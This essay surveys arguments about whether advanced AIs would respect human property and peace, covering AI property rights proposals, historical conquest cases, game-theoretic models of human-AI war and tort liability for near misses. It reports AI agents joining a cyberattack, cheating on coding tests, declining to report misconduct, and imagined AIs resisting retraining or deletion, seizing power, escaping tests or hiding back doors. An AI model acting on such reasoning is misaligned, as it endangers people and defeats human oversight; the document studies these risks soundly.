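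Both restraints weaken if an obvious line divides the two sides. The plotters then hardly need to recruit, since everyone can guess who will side with whom, and the robbery looks like a special case that threatens nobody else. Hanson therefore recommends that humans and AIs live among each other and use the same institutions.

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi bases a detailed argument on the fear of being the next victim. Assadi works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. He proposes that AIs with lasting goals should be able to earn wages, own property and make contracts. An AI with savings would be harmed by anything that made property less secure, including theft from humans. Unlike Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who make a similar proposal, he does not assume that AIs will want to buy human labour.

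Assadi's example is Alaska, where property is worth about $1 trillion, not counting what the federal government owns. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. Assadi thinks the main reason they don't take Alaskans' property is that everyone else would then expect to be robbed too. People would work and invest less, so there would be less to buy, even for those who weren't robbed. In the AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he also cites Russia after the Bolsheviks seized most of its land and factories. By his figures, industrial output fell by 80% and the population of Moscow and Petrograd by almost 60%.

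Neither example quite fits humans who do no work. The Bolsheviks took property from the people who grew the food and ran the factories, during a civil war. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Assadi, objected that Alaskans also produce things, could resist to some extent and are much like other Americans. AIs might settle on a rule that only those who produce nothing lose their property, and a working AI would have no reason to feel threatened by that rule.

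Assadi replied that newer systems will eventually replace a working AI, which will then live on its savings, as humans did before it. This assumes that AI keeps improving after humans become obsolete, which both men think plausible, and that old AIs fall behind. Assadi considered that continual upgrades might keep old AIs useful, but asked why upgrades could not do the same for humans. Filan answered that designers can build an AI to be upgraded, while the human brain did not evolve for that. An AI that expects to be upgraded indefinitely has less reason to protect the retired.

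### A strike by the weaker AIs

Filan then considered AIs so capable that nothing will ever replace them. They do 60% of the work in the economy, weaker AIs do the other 40%, and humans do none. The stronger AIs do not fear being robbed, but if they robbed humans, the weaker AIs might stop working for fear of being next.

Some invented numbers show how much protection this could give. Suppose the economy produces 100 units a year, the property of humans is worth 5 units to the stronger AIs, and a year-long strike would cost them 40. The threat protects humans if

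chance of a strike × 40 > 5,

so a strike has to be likelier than one in eight. In the earlier silver example, the chance of enforcement had to exceed 40%. A much less reliable enforcer is enough here because the penalty is eight times the gain.

The weaker AIs might not have to carry out a threat, because some of the penalty would follow from the theft without anyone intending to punish it. An AI that expects to lose its savings has less reason to work and invest. The farmer who threatened to burn a robber's barns, by contrast, needed some further motive to do it after the robbery.

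However, that part could be much smaller than 40. Assadi himself says the weaker AIs might merely become more troublesome to employ. If they kept working but demanded 10% higher wages, the stronger AIs would lose 4 units a year, and the theft would still be profitable unless the higher wages lasted longer than 15 months.

The value of 5 for human property may also be too low, since humans own nearly everything today. If their property were worth 20, a strike would have to be more than 50% likely to deter the theft. If it were worth more than 40, even a certain strike would not be enough. In this example, humans would therefore be safest once they had become relatively poor. Assadi expects AIs to end up with most of the world's property anyway, because they will earn more.

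The stronger AIs could also prepare for the strike. In the table below, the chance of the strike is 25% if they don't prepare. Both this figure and the costs of preparing are invented.

| What the stronger AIs do | Chance of a strike | Cost of a strike | Cost of preparing | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rob humans without preparing | 25% | 40 | 0 | 5 behind |
| Share 2 units of the proceeds with the weaker AIs | 5% | 40 | 2 | 1 ahead |
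| Keep copies of themselves ready to do most of the weaker AIs' work | 25% | 10 | 1 | 1.5 ahead |
| First replace the weaker AIs with new ones that would not strike | 0% | 40 | 3 | 2 ahead |

In Weingast's model, the ruler robbed one group and shared the proceeds with another. If stronger AIs offered weaker AIs a share of what they took from humans, the weaker AIs should refuse if they expect to lose more later as a result. Suppose they own 20 units of property and are offered 2 more. Accepting is a bad bargain if letting the theft pass raises their chance of losing everything by more than ten percentage points. The stronger AIs would therefore try to convince them that what happens to humans will never happen to an AI.

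Filan suggested that an AI could take over a weaker AI's computers and run copies of itself on them, whereas the other states could not fill a conquered Alaska with copies of themselves. This makes it tempting to rob weaker AIs as well as humans. Assadi answered that AIs who saw this coming could wreck their own computers first, since a computer is much easier to destroy than land. Filan thought that owners would guard valuable computers better. Neither had much evidence, because nobody has yet had to defend a computer from the AI running on it.

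Assadi also argued that small, cheap models will always suit simple, repetitive jobs, so anyone who killed the existing ones would have to build more. Those jobs may remain, but the stronger AIs could give them to new models that had no savings to protect and had never learned to strike. The threat of a strike protects humans only while the AIs that would be robbed next have some control over what replaces them.

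### Whether AIs would see humans as fellow owners

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it, doubt that the weaker AIs would feel threatened. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they imagine two AIs that agree never to touch each other's things without negotiating. Nothing obliges them to include humans in the agreement. A man who takes eggs from a hen in his barn doesn't become known as a thief, and his neighbours don't start locking their doors. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI could likewise rob humans without losing the trust of other AIs.

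They also think AIs may not need to judge one another by reputation. One AI might inspect another's mind to see whether it plans to steal, or redesign itself so that others could check it. Two AIs could supervise the building of a third that both trusted to represent their interests. Humans could not safely join this arrangement because they could not tell an honest design from one that would cheat them. If AIs can verify each other like this, an AI that watches another rob humans learns nothing new about its own safety.

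Yudkowsky and Soares compare a future in which humans own most things to a city whose laws give most of the property to mice. Few would expect the mice to keep it, even though nobody could say exactly how the people living there would end up in control.

Assadi disputes that AIs could verify each other so well. Today's AIs are neural networks, whose workings are opaque even to the AIs themselves, so sharing the contents of their minds may prove little. If two AIs jointly built a machine to enforce a treaty, one could hide a back door that a less skilled partner might not find. AIs would then still have to predict each other's behaviour from past actions, including anything they had done to humans.

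Assadi also thinks mice and hens are the wrong comparison. He cites the AI researcher Katja Grace, who argued that people do not trade with ants mainly because ants cannot understand an offer. If they could, we might pay them to clean the insides of pipes. Humans can already make and keep contracts with AIs. Assadi prefers to compare humans to a man selling ice cream on a beach, who understands very little of how Amazon organises its business. Amazon does not rob him, even though it is vastly better at coordinating people.

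However, if Amazon robbed the ice cream seller, it would have to answer to police and courts stronger than itself, and the people who run those courts have more in common with the seller than with a corporation. The seller's safety is evidence that a big difference in skill need not lead to robbery where such courts exist. It leaves open whether AIs would run courts that protected humans.

Filan tested the fear of being next against people's treatment of pigs. If people thought as Assadi expects AIs to think, they might stop killing pigs to avoid setting an example for more capable beings. Assadi replied that pigs do not respect anyone else's life, and that most people have never considered how future AIs might treat them. But Filan's impression was that most people who work on the risks of AI still eat meat, though they have considered this and have an unusually good reason to worry about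 the precedent.

Much therefore depends on whose losses would alarm AIs. The study of 60 societies found that third parties mostly punish offences against their own community, so humans would need AIs to count them as part of theirs. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026), an experiment with present-day agents, is mildly encouraging. Agents strongly favoured others with the same group label when they could not keep the points for themselves, but the label's effect largely disappeared when they could. The remaining favouritism came from copying the group's past behaviour. This suggests that being called "AIs" would not by itself unite AIs against humans, but that a habit of favouring other AIs could spread once it had started. Other agents could not bribe members to leave an established group, although they could get weaker models to leave by inviting them.

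Assadi says his argument would not hold if one AI, or a tightly coordinated society of them, quickly outgrew the rest of the world economy. It would not need anybody else's work, so it would have no reason to fear others withholding it, and property rights would not restrain it. He puts the chance of such an explosion in AI software at 5–10%, mainly because he expects shortages of chips and data to slow it down. Yudkowsky and Soares think it is hard to say whether a single AI will dominate, and they consider that uncertainty reason enough not to rely on competition between several. Assadi puts the risk of outcomes such as human extinction or enslavement at about 5–10% even if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't.

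### Cherokee farms, Tasmania and the Indian princes

People who expect AIs to rob humans often point to what technologically stronger societies did to weaker ones. Assadi thinks they exaggerate, because most conquerors left the conquered with much of their property. His argument also depends on whether the victims already shared a property system with the people who robbed them, and whether the robbery made the robbers' own property less secure.

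The Cherokees of the American South did share much of this system. They had treaties with the United States, farms, a newspaper and, from 1827, a written constitution. Thomas Jefferson had wanted tribes like theirs to take up modern farming, after which they would need less land and could give up the rest. Assadi describes this plan as a half-forced sale, but it would have left the tribes with secure borders. White settlers moved onto Cherokee land anyway, and President Andrew Jackson sided with the settlers. In 1838 soldiers forced out most of the roughly 16,000 Cherokees who remained in the East, and perhaps a quarter of them died.

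Assadi argues that this was a mistake even on selfish grounds, because other tribes learned that they could not trust American treaties and fought harder. The policy did harm the United States, which lost about 1,500 soldiers, most of them to disease, in a seven-year war to remove the Seminoles from Florida.

But there is little sign that robbing the Cherokees made white Americans' own property less secure. Georgia gave Cherokee land to its white citizens by lottery, and the winners could farm or sell it like any other land. The historian Claudio Saunt describes how Southern planters, and Northern financiers who backed land speculators, profited from the removals of Native peoples. White citizens saw the government break its treaties but evidently did not conclude that their own farms would be next. This is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares predict, that a group will respect property among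 its own members while robbing outsiders.

The Cherokees also had many sympathisers on the stronger side. The House of Representatives passed the removal law by only 102 votes to 97, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. None of this stopped the removal. A court of AIs that sided with humans would likewise need somebody willing to enforce its rulings.

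Filan also took the case as a warning that even if robbing humans would be a mistake for every AI, each might have a small chance of making it, and once one did, the others would have less reason to hold back. If that chance were 0.5% for each AI, as he suggested, and 200 AIs acted independently, the chance that at least one would rob humans would be about 63%. Assadi agreed that this was worrying, but thought AIs might police one another, as the United States should have policed the settlers.

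British settlers took all of Tasmania. Assadi regards this as the clearest case in which the stronger side gained by taking everything. His reasons are that the difference in technology was enormous, the two sides had no shared law, and the Tasmanians had no authorities with whom the British could negotiate. The historian Henry Reynolds disputes the last of these. He argues that Aboriginal leaders agreed in the early 1830s to leave for Flinders Island on terms they had negotiated with the governor's agent. In 1846 survivors on the island petitioned Queen Victoria and reminded her of that agreement.

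If Reynolds is right, the Tasmanians could bargain but had nobody to enforce the bargain. The British government was strong enough to enforce it. It warned the governor that wiping out the Tasmanians would stain its reputation, but it let the settlers keep the island, and the way they had acquired the land did not make their titles any less secure.

India fits Assadi's argument better. The British did not seize all property there, and some royal houses older than British rule kept their lands until 1948. In the years before 1857, the East India Company took over several states whose rulers died without an heir it would accept, and then the kingdom of Awadh, whose ruler was its ally. A large rebellion followed in northern India. Historians disagree about how far the annexations caused it, but the British seem to have concluded that taking one prince's state frightened the others. In 1858 the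 British government promised to respect its treaties with the remaining princes and to seek no more territory.

But the princes were useful as well as potentially dangerous. They governed large areas cheaply, and several had helped the British during the rebellion. Other conquerors spared people for similar reasons. According to Assadi, the Spanish gave the Aztec royal family noble status because this made Mexico easier to run. He also describes a Mongol nobleman who persuaded his rulers to tax the Chinese instead of killing them and turning their fields into pasture. Humans who could neither work nor govern would not have this protection.

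### What AI agents do about other agents' misconduct

No experiment has given AIs their own savings and then let one of them rob humans. Researchers have tested parts of this problem, starting with whether an agent in a group will notice that something is wrong.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's models to build a program that chose which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions said that a missed case would be fatal, but also set a cost limit under which no program could catch nearly every case. The researchers compared an agent working alone with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's.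 In another task, keeping misinformation out of news recommendations, the same model's team did only 3 points worse.

The teams in the sepsis task were less likely to test the finished program and discover that it would let patients die. When they did discover it, their agents were more likely to ignore the problem or treat it as someone else's job. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, though the connection was much weaker in the news task. Putting one agent in charge of safety and having the manager write down what the whole system had to achieve helped most reliably. Icelandic law dealt with a similar problem by naming one relative as principal.

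The agents in these teams had a common goal, and there was no wrongdoer to confront. The experiment is therefore evidence about whether AIs would notice a harm to humans and feel responsible for it, but not about whether they would punish anyone. A weaker AI that risked losing its job or its computers by acting would have more reason than these agents to leave the matter to others.

In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) gave teams of three agents programming tasks that no honest solution could fully pass. In some teams, a scripted fourth member announced that it had cheated. About 30% of the 420 agents in those teams mentioned the cheating in their final report to the user. The two Claude models did so 87–97% of the time, and the five models from other companies did so 0–20% of the time. Hardly any agents confronted the cheater, though two Claude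 Opus agents urged it to tell its user.

Reporting had no downside for these agents, and the cheat could not retaliate, so the figures may be optimistic for more dangerous situations. News of the cheating also encouraged some agents to cheat. The share of DeepSeek agents that cheated rose from 78% when the fourth member stayed silent to 98% when it announced that it had cheated. Filan worried about this kind of chain reaction, although here the agents were copying a shortcut in a programming test.

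The large differences between models suggest that training matters a great deal, and it can also make agents less willing to report. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work in organisations of up to nine agents that shared one reward, and tested it at different stages of training. In one test, other agents pressed the model to join a cyberattack. It never took part, but the share of runs in which an agent alerted the human evaluation team fell from 77% early in training to zero by the end.

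In another test, the agents could take control away from a committee of humans, but none did so at any stage. At first they raised concerns with an independent inspector in every run, but from the second checkpoint on, they did so in at most 7% of runs. In a third test, involving a falsified safety report, reporting fell and then recovered. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because training never rewarded it, but they could not establish this from their experiments. An AI does not deter attacks on humans if it only refuses to take part and doesn't report other AIs that do.

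Something similar happened outside the laboratory in 2026. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes a security incident in which OpenAI agents found each other through a shared store of software. Most of the agents active there joined an attack, and human security teams discovered it.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues also tested whether penalties restrain agents. They put ten agents in a simulated town where the agents could punch, threaten and rob one another. All ten ran on a Grok model because Grok agents had been the most violent in an earlier simulation of this kind. Agents could report crimes, and the software automatically punished the offender if it could confirm the report.

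The agents reported about a third of the crimes. An agent gained 80 points of influence by threatening someone and lost 210 if a report of the crime was proven. Even if the software could prove every reported crime, the expected penalty was only about 69 points, which was less than the gain. The agents would have had to report more than 38% of crimes for the expected penalty to exceed the gain. One agent, which had been instructed to stir up conflict, committed 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 penalties. It typically offended again within an hour of game time after each penalty. Offenders also committed 32 crimes against agents who had reported crimes, which gave witnesses a good reason to stay silent.

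The other nine agents behaved more as deterrence theory predicts. They committed 28 crimes when a report might fail for lack of proof, and 11 when they knew the software could prove every real crime. These counts are small and come from five runs of each kind, all with the same model. But they suggest that reliable penalties may restrain ordinary agents and still fail to stop one instructed to cause trouble.

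In another version, the agents belonged to three organisations, one of which ran the system that judged complaints. When that organisation cheated, its agents got away with 71 crimes, and it upheld none of the 42 complaints about them. The victims complained more as time went on, but they did not strike back. No agent in any run proposed expelling one of the cheating organisation's agents, although the rules allowed it. Two of the researchers had designed the record-keeping method that they recommended as a remedy, but this result does not depend on how well the method works.

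AI agents do not seem to propose punishing each other unless a designer has given them a way to do it. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), groups of agents discussed what rules they should live under. In 30 trials, none proposed that members pay to punish each other, and they left all penalties to the software or an overseer. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), some agents that were given a way to punish used it on the most generous player, and cooperation did not improve. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), models trained to reason at length often stayed out of a group with rewards and punishments and free-rode on others' contributions.

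AI agents can act more like human bystanders when instructed to. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), agents playing human roles punished a selfish player 64.8% of the time when others could see and 48.9% of the time when nobody could. This probably reflects what the models have learned about humans more than what they would do when not playing a role.

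The model that Zarov and colleagues trained responded to the threat of punishment. When a game allowed punishment, agents put 94–97% of their money into a common fund throughout training. Without punishment, they were putting in only about half by the end of training.

A strike on behalf of humans would also require the weaker AIs to trust each other to take part. Zarov and colleagues tested this kind of trust with a game in which each of eight agents could take a small, certain reward or try for a larger one, which required at least six of them to try. Early in training, 98% tried for the larger reward, but by the end only 56% did. In their written reasoning, the agents worried mostly that too few others would join. If the stronger AIs could make each weaker AI doubt that the rest would stop work, they could prevent a strike without bribing every one.

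## Laws humans can make in advance: rights for AIs and damages for near misses

A strike by weaker AIs would protect humans only if those AIs chose to strike. Humans have more control over what they do beforehand, while they still run the courts and own the data centres. Legal scholars have proposed two ways to use that time. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes giving AIs legal rights, so that an AI has something to lose by attacking humans. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes making developers pay heavily for small accidents that could have become catastrophes. These penalties are meant to deter developers, and would not deter an AI that has already escaped their control.

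### Why both sides attack under present law

Salib and Goldstein consider AIs that are roughly as capable as humans and whose goals partly conflict with ours. Under current law, such an AI is its owner's property. If it spends time on its own goals, the owner loses money and has reason to retrain or delete it. Either would prevent the AI from achieving its goals, so it has reason to resist. Police, courts and perhaps armies would side with the owner, which gives the AI a reason to disable humans in general.

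Their model has two players, humans and AIs, and each can attack the other or leave it alone. An attack is an attempt to disable the other side for good. Human attacks include shutting the AIs down or retraining them.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | AIs 1,000, humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | AIs 3,000, humans 3,000 |

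If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 otherwise. The AIs do better by attacking in both cases, and so do humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if both held back.

The numbers are invented, and only their order matters. The order depends on the assumption that a surprise attack usually works and leaves plenty to take. If an attack on a peaceful opponent were worth only 2,500, because it might fail or would ruin too much, neither side would gain by breaking the peace.

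Threatening to punish AIs would not help here, because an AI that expects its owner to delete it anyway has nothing more to lose.

### Why a right not to be harmed does little

Some philosophers want AIs to have basic protections, such as a right not to be deleted, in case AIs can suffer. Salib and Goldstein ask whether such protections would also make humans safer. An owner who could not delete an AI could still make it work constantly. In their example, if the AI puts up with this, its payoff is 1,500 and the humans' payoff is 3,500. The AI obeys because it would get only 1,000 by rebelling, and humans keep exploiting it because they would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone.

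This peace is fragile. Suppose a successful surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. To stop the AIs rebelling, humans must now leave them more than 1,000 and keep less than 2,999 for themselves. Humans would do better to leave the AIs alone and take 3,000, but then the AIs would attack to get 3,999, so no level of protection keeps the peace. Even with the original numbers, humans who stopped exploiting the AIs out of kindness would be in more danger.

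The AIs also have little reason to trust the promise, because everything the protection gives them comes from humans, who could gain by withdrawing it later.

### Trade that both sides would lose

Humans and AIs could sign a treaty not to attack each other, but no court could enforce it, because an attack might leave no court and nobody to sue. Salib and Goldstein therefore rely on much smaller agreements. For example, a company might give an AI computing time to use as it likes, and the AI might design a vaccine in return.

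Without a court, a trade that would benefit both sides can fail. Suppose an honest exchange is worth 3 units to each side. If one side takes what it was promised and gives nothing back, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both cheat, each gets 1. Each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, so no trade takes place. If each can sue the other, a cheater has to pay damages and ends up with 2, so both keep their word and get 3.

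Each side gains only three units per exchange, compared with 5,000 from a successful attack, but an attack ends trade that could otherwise continue. After 1,667 exchanges each side has gained 5,001 units, so each does better by trading than by attacking at the start, as long as it expects the other to trade too.

For this to work, AIs would also need the right to own property, or anyone could take what they earned. They would need the right to sue for damage too, or humans could force them into bad bargains by threatening to destroy them. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which confiscated the assets of its victims, many of them merchants. Foreigners who had lent to those merchants could not get their money back and became reluctant to deal with any Portuguese merchants.

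Owning property also makes an AI easier to punish. A court could fine an AI that had savings or ban it from some kinds of business, fitting the penalty to the offence.

War is still possible. If the AIs expect humans to attack, they do better by attacking too, because they get 1,000 instead of nothing. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights before AIs are dangerous. Humans could make such weak AIs work for free, so paying them would be a costly way to show that humans mean to cooperate.

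The model overstates how safe peace is. It gives an attacker 5,000 in total, no matter how much it has already earned by trading. A real AI could presumably keep its earnings and add the 5,000, so it would weigh the gain from attacking against the trade still to come, and its past trade would not restrain it.

In the model, an exchange in the distant future is also worth as much as one today. Salib and Goldstein say discounting the future would generally just mean that more exchanges were needed, but more exchanges are not always enough. If each exchange carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of being the last, an AI can expect about 1,000 more, worth 3,000 units, so attacking for 5,000 is better. Trade is worth more only if the risk is below about 1 in 1,667.

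There is some evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace. A review of research on trade and war found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. The people in these studies could expect to have things to sell each other for generations, but humans and AIs may not be able to expect that.

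### When human work is worth nothing

Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails if humans have nothing to offer AIs. Humans could sell land, energy and computers for a while, but once AIs had bought what they wanted, only human labour would be left to trade. Assadi's argument does not depend on human labour, because it relies on AIs fearing for their own property.

They think human labour could stay valuable even if AIs did every job better. Their example is Alice, a lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. Betty would take an hour and charge $300. Alice hires Betty anyway, because the half hour she saves is worth $500 to her.

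An AI can copy itself, so it may never run short of time, but it could run short of computer chips or electricity. Salib and Goldstein imagine an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers. If it is short of chips, it may pay humans to look after its servers, because any chip it used to control a repair robot could be looking for primes instead. If it is short of electricity, humans compete with it for the energy they need to grow food and heat their homes, so it would do better to seize the power stations and let people starve.

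Even where humans keep this kind of advantage, their wages may not be enough to live on, and the AI may gain very little from hiring them. If each exchange were worth 0.03 units to the AI instead of 3, it would need about 167,000 exchanges to gain as much as it would from a successful attack.

Humans could also try to reduce what AIs would gain from an attack. Salib and Goldstein suggest a "dead hand" system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs took over. Most ordinary computing does not need such chips, so losing them could hurt AIs much more than humans. Like the Soviet Perimeter system, it could go off by mistake, though it would destroy factories rather than cities. It would not deter an AI that could disable it first.

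### When power shifts too fast for a bargain

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* gives reasons to doubt that humans and AIs could keep a bargain at all. It starts from a standard model of why countries usually avoid war. Suppose two sides dispute 100 units of resources. War would destroy 20, and the winner would take the rest. If the sides are equally strong, each can expect 40 from fighting, so both prefer any split that gives each more than 40.

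This reasoning can fail if one side is about to become much stronger. Suppose the two sides are fighting about who gets 100 units a year for ten years, and AIs have a 30% chance of winning a war now but a 90% chance next year.

| | Humans' yearly average from war | AIs' yearly average from war | Most that AIs would let humans have in peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 56 | 24 | 76 |
| From next year | 8 | 72 | 28 |

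Humans can expect 560 units over the ten years if they attack now. If they keep the peace, they can get at most 352, even if the AIs give them everything in the first year, because they can get at most 28 a year after that. Attacking is better for them, and AIs that foresee this have reason to strike first.

If the AIs promised humans 60 every year and kept the promise, humans would get 600 in total instead of 560, and the AIs would get 400 instead of 240. But from the second year on, the AIs could get 72 a year by fighting and only 40 by keeping the promise, so humans have no reason to believe them. If the AIs' chance of winning rose only to 35%, humans could still hope for up to 72 a year and would have no need to attack.

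Goldstein therefore worries most about sudden increases in power. He notes that new abilities have sometimes appeared abruptly as developers trained larger models, and that AIs may speed up their own development. Countries have gone to war over smaller changes. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from building weapons that would have shifted the balance of power. Some bargains would themselves cause such a shift. If AIs agreed to let humans keep an off-switch, for instance, they would be less able to resist humans' next demand.

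War is also more likely when the two sides disagree about who would win. If humans and AIs each think they have a 70% chance, each expects 56 units from fighting, and 100 units cannot be split to give both that much. Goldstein considers such a disagreement especially likely between humans and AIs. They have never fought each other, test scores are weak evidence of how an AI would fight a war, and some people may assume that AIs will always be docile.

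A war would also be hard to limit once it started. Human armies sometimes spare civilians because they want the enemy to spare theirs, but AIs may have no civilians. Goldstein mentions the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 proposal to publish a list of the retaliation that each attack would bring. Humans could announce, for example, which group of data centres they would destroy for each city they lost. This resembles the lists of payments in Germanic law, except that nobody would receive compensation.

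Goldstein's main remedies are to measure AIs' abilities better and to limit how fast they grow. Salib and Goldstein likewise would not give AIs a right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. The trading rights therefore depend on other rules that keep AIs from becoming too strong to punish.

An AI that breaks such a rule may not have hurt anyone yet. Salib and Goldstein would set the penalty by how much closer the violation brought the AI to escaping human control. Weil would similarly make developers pay damages for harm they risked but did not cause.

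### Charging for a catastrophe before it happens

Tort law lets people sue for injuries that did not come from a broken contract, such as those from a car crash. Damages normally cover what the victim lost. Such damages cannot deter a developer from risking everyone's lives, because if everyone died, nobody would be left to sue. Even Lord Campbell's Act, which allowed claims over wrongful deaths, required a surviving relative.

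Smaller disasters can also be too large for ordinary damages. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that price, a developer whose AI killed a million people would owe $10 trillion and go bankrupt long before paying it all. Weil points out in Noema, an online magazine, that once the damages are enough to bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to care how many more people it harms.

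*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes making developers pay more after smaller accidents that could have been far worse. Victims would receive ordinary compensation plus punitive damages for the larger risk the developer had taken. In Weil's example, a system has a 0.2% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, so the expected harm is $2 billion. Split among 100 plaintiffs, that is $20 million each on average, so even someone with a minor injury would have good reason to sue.

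If the accident was unlikely, the damages have to be higher, because the developer will usually escape without paying. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil considers a system with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone. Counting only people now alive, 8 billion deaths at $10 million each come to $80,000 trillion, and a millionth of that is $80 billion. If the system has a one-in-a-hundred chance of causing a warning accident, the damages after one must be $8 trillion to make the developer's expected payment $80 billion.

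No firm could pay that. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil describes a developer whose system has the same one-in-a-million risk and a 50% chance of earning $100 billion, for an expected profit of $50 billion. If the firm is worth $1 trillion and can lose no more than that, releasing the system is a good bet for the developer but a bad one for the world.

| Chance of a warning accident | Damages needed | What the firm expects to lose |
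|---|---|---|
| Certain | $80 billion | $80 billion |
| 1 in 10 | $800 billion | $80 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $8 trillion | $10 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $80 trillion | $1 billion |

The threat of damages outweighs the $50 billion profit only in the first two rows. To deter this firm, a warning accident has to be at least 5% likely. Near-miss damages therefore work best against dangers that would probably cause smaller accidents first, and they do little about a system that seems safe until it kills everyone.

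### What compulsory insurance adds

Weil would also require developers to buy insurance before releasing a dangerous system. In one version, a regulator would estimate the worst harm the system could do and set the amount of cover. The developer could release the system only if an insurer offered that cover at a price the developer could afford.

An insurer would charge for the risk in advance. If it had a one in a hundred chance of paying out $8 trillion, it would have to charge a premium of at least $80 billion, which the developer would pay whether or not an accident happened. The developer expects a profit of only $50 billion, so it would not release the system.

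No insurer would offer this policy. Weil told AXRP that existing policies tend to stop at around $10 billion, one eight-hundredth of the damages in this example. If a warning accident has a one in a hundred chance of happening, $10 billion is enough only for an extinction risk of up to about one in 800 million. Weil's paper assumed that insurers might eventually cover $1 trillion, which would be enough for a risk of about one in 8 million. Requiring cover for the full damages would therefore effectively ban systems more dangerous than that.

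Insurance also helps because an insurer may take the danger more seriously than the developer does. Weil's example is Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who does not believe that AI poses a serious risk of extinction. Developers who share that view may ignore near-miss damages because they don't expect to pay them, but they still have to persuade an insurer to cover them. However, insurers have no record of past AI catastrophes to base their prices on.

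Insurers have no financial reason to care about extinction itself, since nobody would be left to file a claim. They would charge for the near misses that courts might punish, so their premiums would be only as accurate as their guesses about what future juries would decide.

### Problems with near-miss damages

A jury would have to decide what the developer should have known about the risk when it released the system. Each side's experts might disagree about that risk by a factor of a thousand. Weil told AXRP that juries need not be precise as long as their estimates aren't consistently too high or too low, since developers respond to the damages they expect on average. This is true of a firm that can pay every award. But if awards above $1 trillion bankrupt the firm, it pays no more when a jury overestimates beyond that point, and it still pays less when a jury underestimates. Random errors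 therefore make the average payment too low.

Robin Hanson earlier suggested a fixed formula, in which punitive damages would grow with the number of items the accident matched on a list of ways that AI could kill everyone. The formula would leave juries less freedom. Weil objects that it treats every item as equally important, and that some items, such as whether an AI was improving itself, are matters of degree.

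Developers could also prevent the accidents that lead to lawsuits without making catastrophe less likely. If a firm cuts the chance of such an accident from one in a hundred to one in a thousand, its expected payment falls by nine-tenths, even if the risk of extinction is unchanged. Weil concedes this danger in the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*.

His answer is to assign most of the punitive damages to accidents whose prevention would also make catastrophe less likely. Suppose one AI causes losses by deceiving the people who oversee it, and another gives a patient bad medical advice. Preventing the deception might reduce the risk of catastrophe nine times as much as preventing the bad advice. If the two kinds of accident cause equal losses, nine-tenths of the punitive damages should go to victims of the deception. That would encourage developers to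 prioritize preventing deception, if a jury could estimate the ratio.

Some of the most informative near misses would lead to no lawsuit. If an AI tries to escape during a test and engineers stop it, nobody outside the company has suffered an injury to sue over. The developer also has less reason to make the attempt public if a future plaintiff could use it in court.

Other critics accept liability but want it to play a smaller part. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see it mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulators have proper rules. Weil replies that nobody in government yet knows which steps would make an AI safe, whereas liability gives developers a reason to find out. He would keep liability even after regulators had written rules. But he accepts that no penalty can help if a developer releases a system that kills everyone when everybody had good reason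 to think it safe.

### Bills and court cases in late 2026

Existing American law is a poor fit for Weil's plan. A victim usually has to prove that the developer was careless, which is hard when experts do not know how much care is enough. Weil would apply strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. American courts already apply strict liability to blasting with dynamite and keeping wild animals. Weil would also drop the rule that courts may award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness.

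The US Constitution is a harder obstacle, because a legislature can drop the requirement of malice but cannot override a constitutional limit. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of punitive damages should reach ten times the ordinary compensation. If a warning accident caused losses of $100 million, punitive damages of nine times that amount would be $900 million, about a nine-thousandth of the $8 trillion in the extinction example.

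Ordinary compensation can also be too low. Weil told AXRP that courts tend to value a death at less than the $10 million agencies use, partly because they leave out what the life was worth to the victim.

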